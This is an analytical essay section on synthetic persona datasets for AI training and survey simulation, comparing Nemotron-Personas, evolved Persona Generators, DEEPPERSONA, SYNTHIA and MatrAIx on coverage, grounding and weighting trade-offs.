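Grounding means building personas from data about real people. Nemotron-Personas uses published population statistics rather than records of individuals. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), the dataset card for an extended US edition, the collection follows real distributions of characteristics including name, sex, age, marital status, education, occupation and location. It covers only adults and includes more than 560 occupations.

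NVIDIA uses a probabilistic graphical model to avoid implausible combinations, such as a three-year-old surgeon. This kind of model stores how likely each value of a field is, given the fields it depends on. Such a model might draw a place first, then an age and sex, then an education level that is common for that place, age and sex, and so on.

No public table shows how all these fields occur together, so NVIDIA has to simplify. In the US edition, it assumes that occupation is independent of location once education, age and sex are known:

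p(occupation | education, age, sex, zip code) = p(occupation | education, age, sex)

A 45-year-old man with a high-school diploma is then as likely to be a commercial fisherman in Kansas as on the coast of Alaska. Places still differ in their mix of occupations because their populations differ in education, age and sex. PersonaFactory draws occupation and region independently, so it doesn't reproduce even those differences.

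NVIDIA also scores each persona on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a table turns each score into a sentence. Very low openness, for instance, becomes "strongly prefers routine and the familiar". For each trait, about 7 per cent of personas fall in the lowest band and about 7 per cent in the highest. If the traits are drawn independently, only about one persona in 220 has both very low agreeableness and very high neuroticism, a combination that might be useful for testing how an assistant handles hostile users.

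A language model, GPT-OSS-120B for the US edition, writes the rest. It first uses the demographic fields and personality sentences to write about the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. It then turns all this into up to nine descriptions, covering work, money, health, sport, the arts, travel and food, plus a short and a long general one.

Much of what a reader would notice about a persona therefore doesn't come directly from the census. For example, the health description has to name specific medical conditions, but NVIDIA doesn't mention any health statistics in its account of the pipeline. If too many of the older personas have arthritis, that comes from the model's associations, as do spending habits and any political views a reader might infer. The personas could therefore show the drift that Li and colleagues found in model-written descriptions, and when Bernardelle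 and colleagues gave the US personas a political test, most did score in the left-libertarian quadrant.

NVIDIA's published checks don't address this because they cover only the sampled fields. They show that the ages form a realistic population pyramid and that the share of people with a bachelor's degree varies between states as it should. Also, if a developer puts only the one-sentence food description into a prompt, the prompt includes only the demographic data which that sentence reveals.

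### Ten countries, and several uses in training

By August 2026, NVIDIA had listed editions of *Nemotron-Personas* for ten countries. NVIDIA counts each description as a persona, so the six million personas in the standard US edition describe one million people.

| Edition | Language | Records | Personas, as NVIDIA counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 1 million | 6 million |
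| Japan | Japanese | 1 million | 6 million |
| India | English, and Hindi in two scripts | 3 million | 21 million |
| Singapore | English | 148,000 | 888,000 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 1 million | 6 million |
| France | French | 1 million | 6 million |
| South Korea | Korean | 1 million | 7 million |
| El Salvador | Spanish | 148,000 | 1 million |
| Vietnam | Vietnamese | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Belgium | Not listed | 1.2 million | 300,000 |

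The Belgian edition has more records than personas, so NVIDIA must have counted one of them differently there.

NVIDIA documents several uses of the personas in its own models besides simulating users in the training data of Nemotron 3 Super. Personas vary the settings of formal logic problems, so that one puzzle is about a teacher planning a field trip and another about a credit counsellor assessing a loan. They also seed requests that a model should refuse, as well as ordinary chat and instruction-following data. NVIDIA used the Japanese edition to seed data for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2-Japanese, a small Japanese model that it reports came first on a Japanese leaderboard.

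NVIDIA also joined many persona records end to end to make training examples for long inputs, a use that doesn't involve persona conditioning.

NVIDIA argues that varied, realistic personas make refusals and other behaviour carry over to more kinds of users. This is plausible, but its account includes no comparison with data made without personas, or with personas from an ungrounded collection such as Persona Hub. The Japanese model's ranking reflects its whole training, so we can't tell from it what the personas added.

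### Searching for a program that spreads personas out

*Persona Generators* replaces a fixed collection of personas with short programs that write a new set for any setting. Each program takes a description of the setting, a few axes on which people might differ, and the number of personas to write. It then prompts a language model, Gemma 3 27B, to write them in two stages.

The first stage writes a brief outline of every persona in the set, including its position on each axis, and can take earlier outlines into account when writing each new one. The second stage expands each outline into a full description separately. This is fast because the descriptions can be generated in parallel, but it means only the first stage can prevent the personas from all being alike.

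To compare programs, the researchers needed settings and a way to measure spread, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 questionnaires, using four established psychological tests as examples. The subjects include American conspiracy theories in 2024, the morale of the Greeks besieging Troy, and job losses to AI in 2035. A questionnaire typically has two or three axes and a set of statements to agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. One, about elderly people in a Japanese village, measures community cohesion, adoption of technology and adherence to tradition. Agreeing that computers make life unnecessarily complicated lowers a villager's score for adopting technology.

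Gemma then answers each question as each persona. The prompt starts with three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the persona is, and what such a person would do. The simulation clears the persona's memory after every question so one answer can't influence the next. Averaging a persona's answers for each axis gives its coordinates, which might be (4.5, 1.7, 4.7) for a villager.

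The main score is coverage, which here is the share of the possible range that lies close to at least one persona. It is estimated from 10,000 random points u:

coverage = share of points u for which min over i of ‖u − z(i)‖ ≤ k

Here z(i) is the position of persona i, and k is a radius chosen so that a set of the same size, spread almost perfectly evenly, would cover 99 per cent of the range. Suppose there is one axis, from 1 to 5, and k is 0.5. Five personas at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cover the whole range, while five spread from 2.8 to 3.2 cover only 2.3 to 3.7, which is 35 per cent of it.

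Five other scores measure the volume the personas enclose, the average and smallest distances between two personas, the radius of the largest empty region, and how far the set diverges from an even spread. Using several scores makes it harder for a program to succeed by exploiting one of them. For example, a few extreme personas can enclose a large volume while leaving the middle empty.

The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best versions. It started from three programs and ran for 500 rounds. In each round, Gemini changed the prompts or the sampling code, often following a suggestion such as adding people with internal contradictions. The new program then wrote 25 personas for each questionnaire in a batch and was scored. Ten separate lines of programs evolved in parallel, and roughly every 100 rounds,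 copies from the strongest lines replaced the weakest.

After the first of these replacements, only descendants of one starting program remained. In that program, a formula spreads the personas' positions evenly over the axes, and the language model only puts those positions into words. The surviving programs also stopped describing personas through invented childhood memories, one of the original methods, and instead described how the person thinks and acts.

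### How far the evolved programs spread their personas

On the ten questionnaires that the search had not used, the best programs reached more than 80 per cent coverage with 25 personas each. The revised version of the study also tested sets of 100. Its baselines were Nemotron-Personas, a prompt for diverse personas, the memory-based program, and name-only personas. For the last two measures in the table, lower is better.

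| Source of the 100 personas | Coverage (%) | Volume enclosed | Average distance | Largest empty radius | Divergence from an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 59 | 0.68 | 3.07 | 2.15 | 26.8 |
| Diversity prompt | 52 | 0.36 | 2.35 | 2.57 | 20.7 |
| Memory-based program | 42 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 2.96 | 27.9 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 31 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 3.05 | 35.6 |
| Name only | 23 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 3.32 | 41.2 |

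The evolved program scores much better than Nemotron-Personas on every measure, but its advantage over the diversity prompt is less clear. Its personas enclose nearly twice the volume, so it is much better at producing extreme personas. But its coverage is only 7 points higher, and the diversity prompt comes closer to an even spread. The researchers had the resources for only one full search, so it is uncertain how much the result would vary if they repeated it.

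The comparison with Nemotron-Personas is somewhat unfair, because the evolved program is given the axes that the questionnaire will measure. One of its personas, a former union electrician named Elias, states his score outright: "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91". The model then has hardly anything to infer when answering whether advanced AI feels like a threat. NVIDIA wrote its personas without these questionnaires in mind, and a sentence about someone's job and hobbies may not indicate their attitude to AI. A fairer test would add a randomly drawn position on each axis to the Nemotron descriptions.

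This problem affects performance on open-ended tasks less. After a simulated car crash, the baseline personas tended to stay polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Some evolved personas comforted each other, while others argued until one demanded the police. The evolved programs also produced a wider range of jokes. But the scores on these tasks were noisy and, unlike the questionnaire scores, didn't rise steadily during the search.

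### Closer to real people as well

*Persona Generators* compared both sets of personas with 1,000 real people's answers to a Big Five personality test. The evolved personas covered 62.9 per cent of the human range, while Nemotron-Personas covered 51.5 per cent. The evolved personas also matched the human distribution much more closely, with a divergence of 0.99 compared with 3.00. This is the paper's most surprising result, because Nemotron-Personas is meant to match a population and NVIDIA samples the same five traits that the test measures.

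The likely explanation is that Nemotron-Personas matches the population's demographics but not its answers. NVIDIA starts with a realistic bell curve for each trait, but that variation can be lost over two rounds of description and a questionnaire that a model answers. As in the studies of flattened groups, the model probably gives similar answers for most of the people described. The average distance of 0.90 in the table, close to that of bare names, fits this explanation.

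If simulated answers are too narrow to begin with, a method that pushes them outwards can bring them closer to people's by accident. The divergence in question is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. Suppose that real scores on a trait follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A simulation with the right average but a standard deviation of only 0.4 has a divergence of 1.71 from the real scores. One that is too wide by a similar amount, with a standard deviation of 1.6, has a divergence of just 0.17. (With p and q swapped, the figures are 0.50 and 0.31, so the narrow simulation is still worse.) Neither simulation matches the population, but the wide one at least includes nearly everyone.

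The result is therefore good evidence that too little variation among simulated people is a bigger problem than too much, but it doesn't show that the evolved personas are a representative sample. A second sample of real people covered 91.1 per cent of the human range, so the evolved personas closed less than a third of the gap in coverage between Nemotron-Personas and real people.

The human data also seem to come from people who took a personality test online, and such volunteers may differ from other US adults. As with the other questionnaires, the evolved program received the five traits as its axes. To separate the effects, the researchers could give Gemma both the Nemotron descriptions and the personality sentences from NVIDIA's extended edition. If the answers then vary as much as people's do, the descriptions caused the narrower spread, rather than the aim of matching a population.

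### Other ways of grounding a persona

A census contains little about what people think or how they live, so several projects have looked for richer sources. *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract 8,496 personal attributes from conversations with chatbots. The system draws age, gender, occupation and location from tables, so that the model can't fall back on its defaults, and then has the model fill in around 200 other attributes one at a time. The conversations determine which attributes a persona can have, but the model chooses most of the values.

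They compared 100 simulated citizens for each of six countries with real answers to six questions from the World Values Survey. For the United States, the simulated answers had a Wasserstein distance of 0.73 from the real ones, against 0.78 for an earlier type of persona and 1.17 for a prompt that specified only the culture. Results were less clear on a personality test in three countries, where the personas' average scores were further from people's than the earlier type's were. The published personality results for Argentina and India are identical to three decimal places for two of the three methods, which is probably a mistake.

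In *SYNTHIA* (2025), Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues had a model write each persona as a first-person life story, based on between 100 and 1,000 posts by one user of the social network Bluesky. Of these stories, 18 per cent contradicted themselves, compared with 63 per cent of life stories that a model had invented without source material.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues then matched the personas to the respondents of two Pew surveys by demographics and compared their opinions. The distances from the real answers were 0.35 and 0.38 for the grounded personas and 0.35 and 0.43 for the invented life stories, so grounding helped with one survey and made almost no difference with the other. Both were far from the human baselines of 0.06 and 0.08.

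*MatrAIx*, from August 2026, combines both kinds of grounding. A program generates most of its 8.3 billion records by drawing up to 1,290 attributes for each, using rules about how the attributes depend on one another. The public selection has just under a million records, and 599,847 of these come from data about real people. More than half of those are based on Wikipedia biographies, so famous people are heavily overrepresented. Others come from Amazon reviews and from surveys, including one of software developers.

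The project's organizers chose the synthetic records to bring the whole selection closer to the world's population by age, region, gender and degree of urbanization. They matched each distribution separately, so the selection could have the right number of old people and the right number of villagers but still put too many of the old people in cities.

People took part in the validation only as raters. Six raters gave 100 profiles extracted from real data an average quality score of 4.1 out of 5. In a separate test, a model judged that simulated users behaved as their profile required in 366 of 400 trials. Neither test compares simulated behaviour with that of real people, and *MatrAIx* states that human studies are still needed before anyone applies its results to real populations.

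### Choosing between the two aims

Covering the range is usually the better aim for training a robust assistant. The assistant has to cope with any user, including hostile, confused and very distrustful ones, and a sample that matches the population contains too few of these to learn from. A census is also a doubtful target because the people who use an assistant aren't a random sample of a country's adults.

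But the developer shouldn't go as far as the opening example. Suh and colleagues found that assistants adapt to the users they train with. If a fifth of the users in the training data deeply distrusted doctors, the assistant might learn to defend medical advice to people who had never questioned it. Mixing ordinary users with an enlarged share of rare ones seems safer. *Persona Generators* did not train an assistant on its personas, so the right proportions are unknown.

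A range-covering set also covers only the axes chosen for it. A program that spreads personas evenly over trust in doctors and anxiety about illness could still make them all fluent English speakers with smartphones.

For claims about public opinion, the sample has to match the population, because the result is a proportion. Matching the demographics isn't enough, since a persona collection can have the right number of retired electricians in Pittsburgh and still misrepresent how they vote. Such claims have to be checked against real answers, and for many questions it would be simpler to use those answers directly.

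*Persona Generators* argues that covering the range is the more flexible choice, because you can always draw a sample from it later that matches any population. This works in principle: weighting each persona by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample gives the weighted sample the right proportions. In the opening example, each persona with very low trust gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.2, or 0.005, and each one with high trust gets 2.5.

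Weighting has a cost, which statisticians express as an effective sample size:

n(eff) = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the 1,000 personas in the example, this comes to about 564. With three independent axes like that one, it falls to about 179, and it keeps falling as the developer adds more axes. The reverse correction is worse. The matching sample has only one persona with very low trust, so to increase the share of such people, the developer would have to count that persona 200 times, which adds no information about how they differ from one another.

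Weighting also requires knowing each group's true share of the population. These shares are available for age and education, but usually not for opinions about a new product or law, which a simulated survey is supposed to measure. Weights also change only how much each persona counts, so if the 200 distrustful patients are all the same caricature, weighting them correctly won't make them more realistic or varied.
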